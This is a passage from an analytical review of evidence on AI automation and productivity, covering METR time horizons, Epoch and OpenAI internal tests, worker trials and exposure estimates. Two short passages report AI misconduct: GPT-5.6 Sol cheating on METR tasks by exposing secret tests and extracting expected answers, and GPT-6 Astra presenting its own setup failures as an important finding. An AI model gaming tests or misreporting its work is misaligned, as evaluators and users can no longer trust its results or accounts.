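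If w rises to 85 percent and the other figures stay the same, the total falls to about 174 minutes, and the work goes 2.3 times as fast. At 100 percent it would go 3.6 times as fast, and nearly all the remaining time would be the review. To save more time, people would have to check faster or stop checking. The estimate somewhat understates the time saved, because a firm would often have a supervisor review a professional's work too, and the formula doesn't count that time. The formula also leaves out the harm from a serious mistake that the reviewer misses, which in medicine or law could outweigh everything saved on the other tasks.

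## Tests on long and open-ended work

The comparisons with professionals mostly used jobs that came with a written brief and the necessary files. Much paid work lasts longer, or begins before anyone knows what a good result looks like. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has produced the best-known measurements of how their success rate changes with task length. Epoch AI and OpenAI have also tested models on the work their own staff do.

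### How METR estimates a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed rating a model by the length of the tasks it can complete. They first timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software and research. Models then attempted the same tasks, and programs scored the results. For each model the researchers fitted a logistic curve, which can be written as

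p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds, t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50 percent.

Suppose a model has a horizon of 12 hours and b is 0.5. The curve then gives it a 67 percent chance on a three-hour task and 33 percent on a 48-hour task. It would succeed at least 80 percent of the time only on tasks of 45 minutes or less. Epoch AI likewise points out that the headline figure in hours on METR's graph depends heavily on the success rate used to define it. The hours also measure how long a person would take, while the model may finish or fail in a few minutes.

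In METR's first results, how long a task takes people was a good predictor of whether models could complete it. The blog version of the study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), reports that the models of early 2025 almost always completed tasks that take people under four minutes and rarely completed those that take over four hours. It adds that these models could not reliably do even fairly low-skill computer work, such as the work of a remote assistant.

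Horizons have grown quickly since. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The estimated growth rate depends on the starting date. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks and found a doubling time of about 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Forecasters who use the same data can therefore disagree enormously, because over two years a horizon grows 13-fold if it doubles every 196 days and almost 300-fold if it doubles every 89 days.

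The latest values are also the least certain. Lee notes that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. METR estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which requires tasks the model fails as well as tasks it completes, and Opus 4.6 completed some of the hardest in the set. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR's tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, lists the next leader, Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, but METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with those tasks.

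Cheating is another source of uncertainty. In June METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. On one task the model's trial submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests, and on another the model extracted source code describing the expected answer. The model's horizon depends heavily on how METR treats such attempts. A client who noticed them would count them as failures. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, so the finding is unlikely to exaggerate the problem.

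### Why success falls steeply in one study and hardly at all in another

In an MIT study of thousands of short text tasks, Mertens and colleagues found that success fell with task length only about a quarter as fast as in METR's data. In the formula above, b is about 0.12 for their curve and about 0.47 for one four times as steep. When the curve is this shallow, the time horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. The MIT curve reaches 50 percent at about 100 hours and 80 percent at under three seconds. The 80 percent figure is not credible because it lies far outside the data. A time horizon is therefore a poor summary wherever length hardly predicts success.

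Part of the difference probably comes from what the models had to produce. In the MIT study every answer was short, and a judge could accept one even if a few sentences were weak. METR's agents had to carry out many steps, and one undetected bug could make a program fail its tests. LeCun's argument about accumulating errors fits multi-step work like METR's much better.

The choice of tasks also matters. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) says that, like most people who build such tests, it mostly makes tasks that models cannot do yet but may be able to do within a year or two. If designers make tasks harder by making them longer, length and difficulty will rise together in the test even where they don't in ordinary work. Mertens and colleagues instead removed tasks on which a language model seemed unlikely to save time, so the long tasks that remained were ones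 that suited a language model.

A third possibility is that a flat curve is the average of several steep ones. The same METR note reports that horizons differ between fields by orders of magnitude. They are similar for mathematics and software but 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on seeing the screen, partly because models perceive images poorly. If half the tasks in a test came from a field with a one-minute horizon and half from a field with a 100-hour horizon, with b equal to 1 in both, overall success would be 58 percent on five-minute tasks and 46 percent on ten-hour tasks. That is a fall of about 13 points, the same as in the MIT data, even though each field's curve is much steeper than the MIT one. A study that covers nearly every occupation will mix fields in this way, while METR's tasks come from a narrower range.

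Evidence from paid work suggests that METR's steep curve does not apply everywhere. The METR note mentions SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs. OpenAI found no relation between a job's price and a model's success on it, although price should reflect the hours involved. The note's author could not explain this. Success on the design and media projects in the Remote Labor Index also did not fall with length. A 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks is therefore weak evidence that a model can do 12 hours of an accountant's or a designer's work. A flat curve does not mean that the work is closer to automation, because if failures are nearly as common on short tasks as on long ones, a firm can't avoid checking by giving the model only short tasks.

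### Tasks that need judgment

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own list of ways its original tasks differ from ordinary work. Programs score every task, so each needs an answer in a fixed format and leaves little room for value judgments. No task involves working with or competing against other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize a single mistake. Witkin concludes that METR's graph provides almost no evidence on whether AI will replace knowledge workers.

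He also objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. This objection applies less to the trend than to the horizon lengths themselves. If these people took twice as long as typical experts on every task, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be the same. The objection about scoring is more serious, because developers train models on the kind of work that programs can score. Epoch AI found that the measures on which progress had clearly sped up were mainly in programming and mathematics, and warned that other work may not have sped up as much.

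METR's update of 20 November 2026 addresses some of this. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) test public models on work relevant to AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that the new set includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer than the original ones. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse on work that requires judgment than on coding.

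In one of the judgment tasks, a model designs a new test of AI systems and METR's researchers score the design. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff did not consider a single AI-designed test useful. The same article says METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Both can be true, since a design may meet a minimum standard and still be no use to a researcher who has better ideas. But the article doesn't explain where the bar is, and the label alone is poor evidence that a model can do this work. On this account, METR's staff would still have to write their own tests.

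In another judgment task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The skill is relevant to AI research because a research manager constantly has to decide whether an argument for an experiment is good before there are any results. Two months earlier, METR (2026) had included a similar task, a set of rated conceptual arguments, among five tasks for Opus 5.5.

These results are not yet enough to establish a trend comparable to the time horizon. A program can score thousands of attempts at a coding task, but someone has to read each proposed test, and readers disagree. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

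Some open-ended work has a measurable result. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and they can change the training method however they like. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the volunteers cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two in 82 recorded steps. METR used interviews and an AI model's reading of the records to estimate that each further 1% improvement takes a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour, though it calls the figure very uncertain.

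METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a version from March 2026. For each model, it calculated an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which the model and a person achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the model is better value. The estimates ranged from $0 to $3,300, and a person would achieve an improvement of about 1.3 percent with $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 percent. The project's maintainer thought that about 70 percent of the models' ideas could in principle be added to the project, but he found many of them unoriginal.

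The people METR interviewed said that most of their time had gone into ideas that didn't work. This bears on premise 1, that human records contain much of what workers know. The project's list of 82 improvements shows what succeeded, but a model that learns from such a list will see little of the trial and error behind it. Part of a researcher's skill is knowing which ideas to abandon early. But a model can run its own failed experiments, as many as the budget allows.

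### What happened when Epoch tested AI on its own work

An organisation that tests AI on its own tasks knows what standard it expects and can include everything a new employee would have to find out. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a test of this kind at Epoch AI, using tasks its staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools, and the researchers graded the results with the rubrics they would apply to a colleague's work.

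The best models in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the rubric items on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it. Work can average 65 percent and still fall short because a good result has to meet all the requirements. If a task had ten requirements, and a model had an independent 65 percent chance of meeting each, it would meet all ten about once in 75 attempts. Hong and colleagues add that models may be passing mainly the easier items, so they may take longer to meet the last third of the rubric than the first two thirds.

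Many of the errors were errors of judgment. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. This mistake is worse than failing to finish the work, because a reader could believe the finding. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphics to follow but produced a cluttered chart, while Epoch's designer made a simple one. Models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis.

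Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt, so Hong and colleagues removed that task from the test, and Epoch now partly automates it. This is the kind of automation that matters to an employer, and it happened because a model reached the required standard on one narrow task. If the researchers remove each task that a model masters, Epoch's average score will understate progress, because the remaining tasks will always be the ones that still need people.

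### OpenAI's records of delegated research

OpenAI has published figures based on far more tasks than Epoch's, drawn from work its researchers gave to agents. Its November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates that in October agents completed 46 percent of research tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent.

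Success varied greatly with the kind of task. Most of these figures are in OpenAI's introduction to the report, and the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) adds those for technical questions and for building environments:

| Task given to an agent | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
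| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference systems, which run finished models | 25% |

Whether a program can check the result does not explain this order. An engineer can measure whether inference code runs correctly and how fast, yet agents did far worse at it than at answering questions, where a wrong answer may be harder to notice. Task length may explain some of the difference, because the table doesn't separate short tasks from long ones, and watching a training run may often be a short task. An inference system is also a large, specialised program that has to fit a company's own machines, so a developer's general training data will contain little that resembles it. Success rates vary similarly across broader categories of work. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of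 two-to-four-hour research tasks*, agents succeeded at 69 percent of communication tasks, 58 percent of analysis and 43 percent of work on research infrastructure between August and October.

A report from two months earlier, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), described how OpenAI estimated success. An AI agent reviewed researchers' sessions and classified whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI then sorted the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain and any point on its graph with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. If the outcomes of open-ended tasks are the hardest to determine, this method leaves out many of the tasks on which METR and Epoch found models weakest. The AI classifier can also be wrong. In a Center for AI Safety test, a different automated judge passed two to three times as many freelance projects as people did.

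In September, OpenAI also reported that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. Successes that needed intervention are augmentation, since a person still directed the work. TechRadar describes the November rates as covering work without human intervention, and the essayist Ramez Naam notes that OpenAI updated its method between the two reports. The November report has its own series from March to October, so comparing months within it is safer than comparing the two reports.

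Researchers still supplied most of the ideas. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026) reports that OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea they named for GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some of these researchers developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said his idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas for both models. Some staff complained that agents lack "research taste" and produce sloppy work that needs close review. Even so, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the latest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024.

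### Whether time horizons overstate real work

Of the objections to METR's graph that use company records, Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026) is the best developed. Naam estimates that agents succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about nine minutes inside Google and about 16 minutes inside OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment because some requests were ambiguous or impossible and some of the agents' tools failed.

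Naam then compares these figures with what the benchmarks imply. Forecasters have noticed that METR's 80 percent horizon doubles with about every five-point rise in Epoch's general index of AI capability, so they use a new model's index score to estimate its horizon. This method gives roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times their real figures. Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80 percent horizon rose far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

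Part of the gap comes from how the two sides measure time. METR timed skilled programmers who were mostly new to the task, and Naam accepts that a specialist might be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own specialists, one of them working at that speed would finish a nine-hour METR task in under an hour, and the 33-fold gap would shrink to about threefold. The benchmark figures are also estimates from an index. The longest 80 percent horizon on the METR chart that Naam reproduces is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview.

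OpenAI's published rates allow a rough check of the claim about growth. If the middle of the two ranges is taken as 2.8 and 5.7 hours, fitting METR's kind of curve gives a 50 percent horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. That is a doubling every five months, not much slower than the four months usually quoted for METR's graph. On the same curves, the 80 percent horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. The 80 percent result deserves little weight by itself because it extrapolates from tasks of several hours to tasks of a few minutes, but it agrees with Naam's. Agents at OpenAI became much better at long tasks they used to fail, but their reliability on short tasks improved much less. The 80 percent threshold matters more for automation, and even that is too low for most work that nobody checks.

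Infobae reports OpenAI's own warning that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. This is a further complication for both OpenAI's claims and Naam's. Suppose an agent succeeds at 80 percent of routine tasks and 20 percent of difficult ones. If researchers give it nine routine tasks for every difficult one, its overall success rate is 74 percent. If the agent then improves to 90 and 40 percent, and researchers respond by giving it equal numbers of each, its overall rate falls to 65 percent, although it has become better at both. Conversely, researchers who learn what an agent is good at can raise its success rate by giving it more of those tasks, without any improvement in the agent.

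OpenAI reported in September that researchers were increasingly delegating longer and higher-level tasks. Sorting the tasks by length corrects for part of this shift, but tasks of the same length may also have become harder. If so, the records understate how much the agents improved, and Naam's evidence of slow growth is weaker than it looks.

Delegation probably affects the level of success in the opposite direction. Researchers have little reason to give an agent work they expect it to fail at, and high-level planning made up only a tiny share of what OpenAI's agents wrote. Across all of a researcher's work, the agents' success rate would then be lower than 46 percent, even on tasks of two to four hours. Naam's case is therefore stronger on how much agents can do now than on how fast they are improving. To measure both, a company would have to give agents a random sample of its tasks every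 few months, including tasks its staff would rather keep, and have people grade the results.

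## Experiments and output records from workers who use AI

OpenAI's records show how often agents finished the work that researchers gave them, but not how much more the researchers achieved than they would have without agents. Measuring that requires comparing workers who have AI with workers who don't. A randomised trial gives a randomly chosen group of workers access to AI, so other differences between them and the remaining workers tend to even out. In a staggered rollout, workers start using AI at different times, and the study compares the change in each worker's output with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same.

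Both designs compare people working with AI to people working without it, and neither tests AI alone. A gain is therefore evidence of augmentation and at most indirect evidence of automation, for instance when workers pass on the AI's output unchanged or stop checking a step.

### The early trials

In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang (2023) gave 453 college-educated professionals short writing tasks typical of their occupations and let half of them use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took 40 percent less time, and the quality of their work rose by 18 percent. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026), which reviews these trials, reports that the time savings went mainly to the less skilled. About two thirds of the ChatGPT users said they had submitted ChatGPT's first draft unedited. For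 these users, the trial came close to measuring automation, though only of short tasks that needed little outside information.

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied the staggered introduction of an AI assistant that suggested replies for 5,172 customer-support agents to use. With the assistant, agents resolved 15 percent more issues per hour on average. The 2023 version of the study put the gain at 34 percent for novices and low-skilled agents and found little effect on experienced, highly skilled ones. The 2025 version reports that the best agents became slightly faster but did slightly worse work.

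One explanation is that the assistant passed on the best agents' habits. Its developers trained it on the company's past conversations, using data that identified the top performers. An agent who already had those habits would gain little, while a new one would improve quickly, which matches the data. The agents also seem to have learned from using the assistant. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) points out that during outages, agents who had used the assistant still handled chats faster than they had before its introduction. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their evidence on the spread of good practice as suggestive. This evidence supports premise 1, since the records contained useful habits that nobody had needed to write down as rules.

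Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the gains were largest on moderately rare problems, which agents had seldom met but which appeared often enough in the training data for the assistant to learn them. This fits the earlier finding that models learn a fact reliably only after many examples. An assistant trained this way helps most with problems that are unfamiliar to the individual worker but that others at the company have handled before.

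*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, reports a trial with 758 consultants from Boston Consulting Group. On tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants who used it were faster and produced better work. The researchers also included a business case chosen to be beyond the model's ability, in which the right answer depended on combining a spreadsheet with notes from interviews. On that case, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than those without it.

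GPT-4 is long out of date, so its failure on that case is weak evidence about current models. But the risk of trusting a plausible wrong answer remains, as GPT-6 Astra's misleading report on its pilot experiment at Epoch AI showed.

Early trials with programmers also found gains. In one trial, developers using GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code, finished a set task 55.8 percent faster. In three field experiments at large firms, a similar assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26 percent on average, and less experienced developers gained the most. These tools completed lines of code or answered questions, but could not work through a task alone as today's agents do.

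### METR's slowdown and its attempt to repeat the trial

METR found the opposite in 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19 percent longer when developers could use the AI tools of early 2025, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. The developers believed that AI had made them faster, and on average they overestimated the time it saved by about 40 percentage points.

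METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks in total. AI reduced the time per task by 18 percent for the returning developers (interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more) and by 4 percent for the new ones (15 percent less to 9 percent more). Both intervals include zero. An independent reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), estimated a speed-up of 6 percent overall and 12 percent on tasks that the developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

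METR considers these numbers unreliable because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the study. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20 hours by hand. Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks that AI doesn't shorten and one 20-hour task that it cuts to two hours. AI reduces her total from 38 hours to 20, but if she keeps the long task out of the study, the data show no saving.

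METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people. Other developers ran several agents at once and struggled to say how long any one task had taken. In its February progress report, METR concluded that recent models speed developers up materially and that the raw data probably understate the effect. The slowdown measured in 2025 therefore no longer fairly describes the effect of AI coding tools, but METR's trial cannot show how large the gain now is.

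Asking people directly gives much higher figures. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When asked how much more valuable their work had become, respondents gave median answers between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. Gains in speed and value can differ because AI changes what people choose to do. For example, a researcher may spend an hour building an interactive dashboard that she wouldn't have built without AI, because it would have taken a week.

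Even the lower answers may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the 40-point error in the first trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR also used records of coding sessions by seven of its staff to estimate that AI had cut the time for the tasks in them by a factor of 1.5 to 13. It treats those figures as a soft upper bound, because people use AI most where it saves the most time, and a tenfold saving on those tasks does not mean a tenfold gain in overall productivity.

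### Whether novices still gain most

Most of the early trials took place within a single occupation or company, where employers had already selected people with similar education. Gálvez and Lombardi (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, recruited 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 without going through employers and paid them according to how well they solved a workplace-style business problem. AI improved everyone's performance, and people with less education gained substantially more. This result supports the early finding in a wider population.

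In a follow-up exercise without AI, the participants' underlying differences in skill still affected the results. Gálvez and Lombardi conclude that AI narrows differences in how well people carry out a task but doesn't remove differences in what they can do alone. The support agents, who kept some of their gains during outages, had used their assistant on the job for much longer than a single exercise.

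A second 2026 trial suggests that inexperience alone does not explain who benefits. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026), people studied a technical subject with either ordinary resources or a language model. The model raised average performance. Skill in drawing out, filtering and checking its answers predicted who gained, while grades and prior knowledge did not. People who lacked this skill gained little, and some did worse. Giving participants maps of the main concepts made results less uneven, so a firm might spread the benefit more widely by standardising how staff use the tool.

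The two results are compatible. A support agent or an essay writer can usually tell whether the AI's suggestion is suitable, but a beginner in a technical field often cannot. Novices will therefore probably gain most when the AI's answer is usually right or easy to judge.

### A test with manual work

Participants in these trials worked on a computer. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether a model's written knowledge also helps people acquire manual skill. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading language models of mid-2025. The participants worked on a set of biology tasks for eight weeks without a teacher. The models did very well on written tests of biology.

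Of the 77 people with language models, 4 (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of tasks, which was the main measure, compared with 5 of the 76 (6.6 percent) without. A difference of this size could easily arise by chance. The models may still have helped a little, since the group with them had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks and tended to get further through the tasks it did not finish. Pooling the data, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, though the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times.

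The trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them. Because so few people succeeded in either group, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is stronger evidence against a very large benefit from mid-2025 models than against a smaller but useful one, and it did not test 2026 models.

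Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any other resource, including any single language model. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstration conveys some laboratory skills better than text does, as Polanyi's account of tacit knowledge would predict. But the trial tested intellectual as well as manual skill. The models often gave wrong answers on a task that required analysing data and choosing materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice. The same problem arises in office work. On the one task where the researchers checked, people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed.

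### Twice as many code changes at one company

Company records can cover years, while trials last hours or weeks. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 28 months of data on 802 developers at a medium-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed set of code changes, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the product.

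The company reached its target after ten months. The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 by April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The company's own measure, which counts only merged requests and includes engineers who produced none, increased by a factor of 2.31.

Not all of this was due to AI, because output across the company was changing for other reasons too. To separate the effects, He and colleagues compared each developer's output with the same developer's earlier output. One of their equations, with the estimated values filled in, is

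log(pull requests) = developer's baseline + 0.143 × A + 0.041 × log(1 + C) − 0.05 × M

A is 1 in months when the developer uses AI, C is the number of lines AI has written for that developer up to the previous month, and M is 1 after the company announced its target. At the usage levels of April 2026, the three terms add up to 0.54, or 1.72 times the baseline. The coefficient on C means that each doubling of accumulated AI code is associated with about 3 percent more pull requests. The estimate that He and colleagues prefer, 1.46 times the baseline, comes from a stricter version that also controls for everything that affected all developers in a given month.

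The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Two other methods give average effects of adoption of only about 14 and 18 percent, neither clearly distinguishable from zero. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use. Productive developers also accumulate AI code faster, so their productivity may explain some of the apparent benefit of practice.

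The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests that developers weren't meeting such a target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Unlike in the early trials, the gain did not differ significantly between junior and senior engineers. Adopting AI was associated with 44 percent more pull requests in projects started since 2022, but only 12 percent more in older ones, an increase that could be due to chance. METR's first trial, in which AI slowed people down, also used mature projects. AI may help less with older code because it tends to depend on past decisions that nobody recorded, but the newer projects also used more modern technology, which could explain some of the difference.

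Reviewing became the bottleneck: by April 2026, the number of pull requests had risen to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers had risen to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 percent. The share that an AI system reviewed rose from 19 to 84 percent. Because the total number of pull requests also grew, the number with no human reviewer rose about ninefold.

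This is the strongest sign of automation in these records, and it concerns checking code more than writing it. A developer still opened most pull requests and may have read the code first, which the data do not show, but often a second person no longer checked it. The company did not have to undo a larger share of its changes afterwards, so quality did not fall suddenly. He and colleagues caution that this measure misses defects that take longer to appear, so it is too early to say that AI reviews code to an acceptable standard.

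### From code to released software

More steps follow a pull request before anyone uses the product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, through the later stages of production. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from exactly a year earlier. They did not use non-adopters from the same year for comparison because some of them may have been using AI privately.

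The effects were large for code and small for finished software. The figures below are for 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Interactive agents write and edit code while the developer supervises. A commit is a saved set of related changes.

| Stage of production | Autocomplete | Interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
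| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

Agents that work on their own added another 34 percent to commits. The three effects on commits add up to the paper's headline figure of 180 percent, and the two effects on releases add up to 30 percent. These totals are not quite comparable because agents that work on their own cannot publish releases, so they add only to commits. Without these agents, commits still rise by about 145 percent, nearly five times as much as releases.

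This was not a trial, so developers may have adopted AI just as they were starting a busy period. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues looked at tools without AI. After developers adopted Docker, which packages software to run on different machines, their commits rose by a lasting 23 percent, compared with 109 percent for interactive agents. The estimate for autocomplete also agrees with earlier field experiments. AI therefore probably does increase commits, though perhaps by somewhat less than estimated. The number of releases is a rougher measure, because one release can contain more improvements than another.

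The gap implies that much of the work needed for a release lies outside writing code and that AI sped up this other work much less. Suppose a release takes ten days, four for coding and six for deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and preparing the release. If AI makes the coding 2.5 times as fast, the release takes 7.6 days, so the developer can produce about 32 percent more releases. Even if the coding took no time, the other six days would limit the increase to 67 percent. Demirer and colleagues fitted a more detailed model to the autocomplete results and also found that extra code is a poor substitute for human effort at the later stages.

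The steps that hold up production can change as tools take on more of them. Autocomplete only helps with typing code, and it raised pull requests by 11 percent. Agents that work alone open pull requests themselves, and they added 72 percent. The company that He and colleagues studied moved the bottleneck further by giving much of the reviewing to AI. Pull requests doubled there, but He and colleagues did not measure releases, so it is unclear whether the company released twice as much software.

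Demirer and colleagues also looked at whether people used the additional software. Between 30,000 and 50,000 new iPhone apps came out each month in 2023 and 2024, and about 100,000 came out in April 2026. But the total number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months, a rough measure of use, did not rise. The share of apps with fewer than ten ratings grew from 79 to 86 percent. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have time to find and try them, which better coding tools will not change. The marketplace data leave out software that companies build for their own use, where a new program may already have users waiting for it.

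The two studies differ on why the effect of agents grows over time. He and colleagues found that it grew as each developer used agents more, but could not separate the effect of practice from that of better models. Demirer and colleagues followed the earliest users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and found that their gains levelled off, then jumped after the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. They attribute the growth mainly to better models. If they are right, trials with older models understate what workers can now do with AI, and firms that adopt agents late lose less from their lack of practice.

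## Estimates of what AI could do and records of what it is used for

Trials and company records cover only a few occupations, mainly programming and customer support. For the rest of the labour market, the evidence consists of estimates of what AI could do, known as exposure, and records of what people ask a chatbot or an agent to do. The usage records rarely show what happened to the result. The gap between estimated exposure and recorded use is large, but part of it comes from how researchers measure each.

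### From whole occupations to tasks

*The Future of Employment* (2013), the best-known early estimate, predates large language models. In it, Frey and Osborne rated 702 US occupations. Together with machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations by hand, judging whether computer-controlled equipment could do all of the job's tasks if enough data were available. They then trained a classifier on these labels, using nine O*NET ratings of things they thought hard to automate, such as manual dexterity, originality, negotiation and caring for others. The classifier gave each occupation a probability of being automatable, which was 94 percent for accountants and auditors. Occupations above 70 percent accounted for 47 percent of US jobs.

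Frey and Osborne's 47 percent was an estimate of what might become technically possible, perhaps within a decade or two, though many readers took it as a forecast of job losses. It left out costs, laws and employers' preferences. Rating whole occupations also raised the figure. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) used survey data on what individual workers do and found that most people in supposedly automatable occupations also had tasks that were hard to automate. They estimated that 9 percent of US jobs were at high risk.

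Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) rated tasks instead of occupations in *GPTs are GPTs*. Human annotators and GPT-4 each sorted O*NET tasks into these groups:

- E1: a language model alone could at least halve the time the task takes, with no loss of quality.
- E2: a language model alone could not, but extra software built around it could, for example by letting it search a firm's files.
- E0: neither could halve the time.

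Their main measure, β, gives half credit for tasks that need extra software:

β = E1 + 0.5 × E2

Here E1 and E2 are the shares of an occupation's tasks in those groups. If an accountant has 20 tasks, of which 4 are E1 and 10 are E2, β is 0.2 + 0.25, or 45 percent. Eloundou and colleagues estimated that about 80 percent of US workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19 percent had at least half exposed. They also estimated that a language model alone could greatly speed up about 15 percent of all tasks, and that extra software would raise this to between 47 and 56 percent. Most of the estimated potential therefore depended on software that companies had yet to build. The annotators had never done most of the jobs they judged.

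### Exposed tasks and exposed hours

A count of tasks can mislead because some take minutes a week and others most of the day. Eloundou and colleagues weighted tasks that O*NET classifies as core at 1 and supplementary ones at 0.5, but a core task can still be quick. Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks*, estimated how much working time each task takes:

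share of time = (f × d) / Σ (f × d)

The frequency f is how often workers do the task each day, and the duration d is how long it takes each time. O*NET surveys give the frequencies but not the durations. The researchers had language models judge which of two tasks takes longer, and calculated durations that agreed with these judgments and added up to a normal working day. They also collected data from workers in several occupations as a check.

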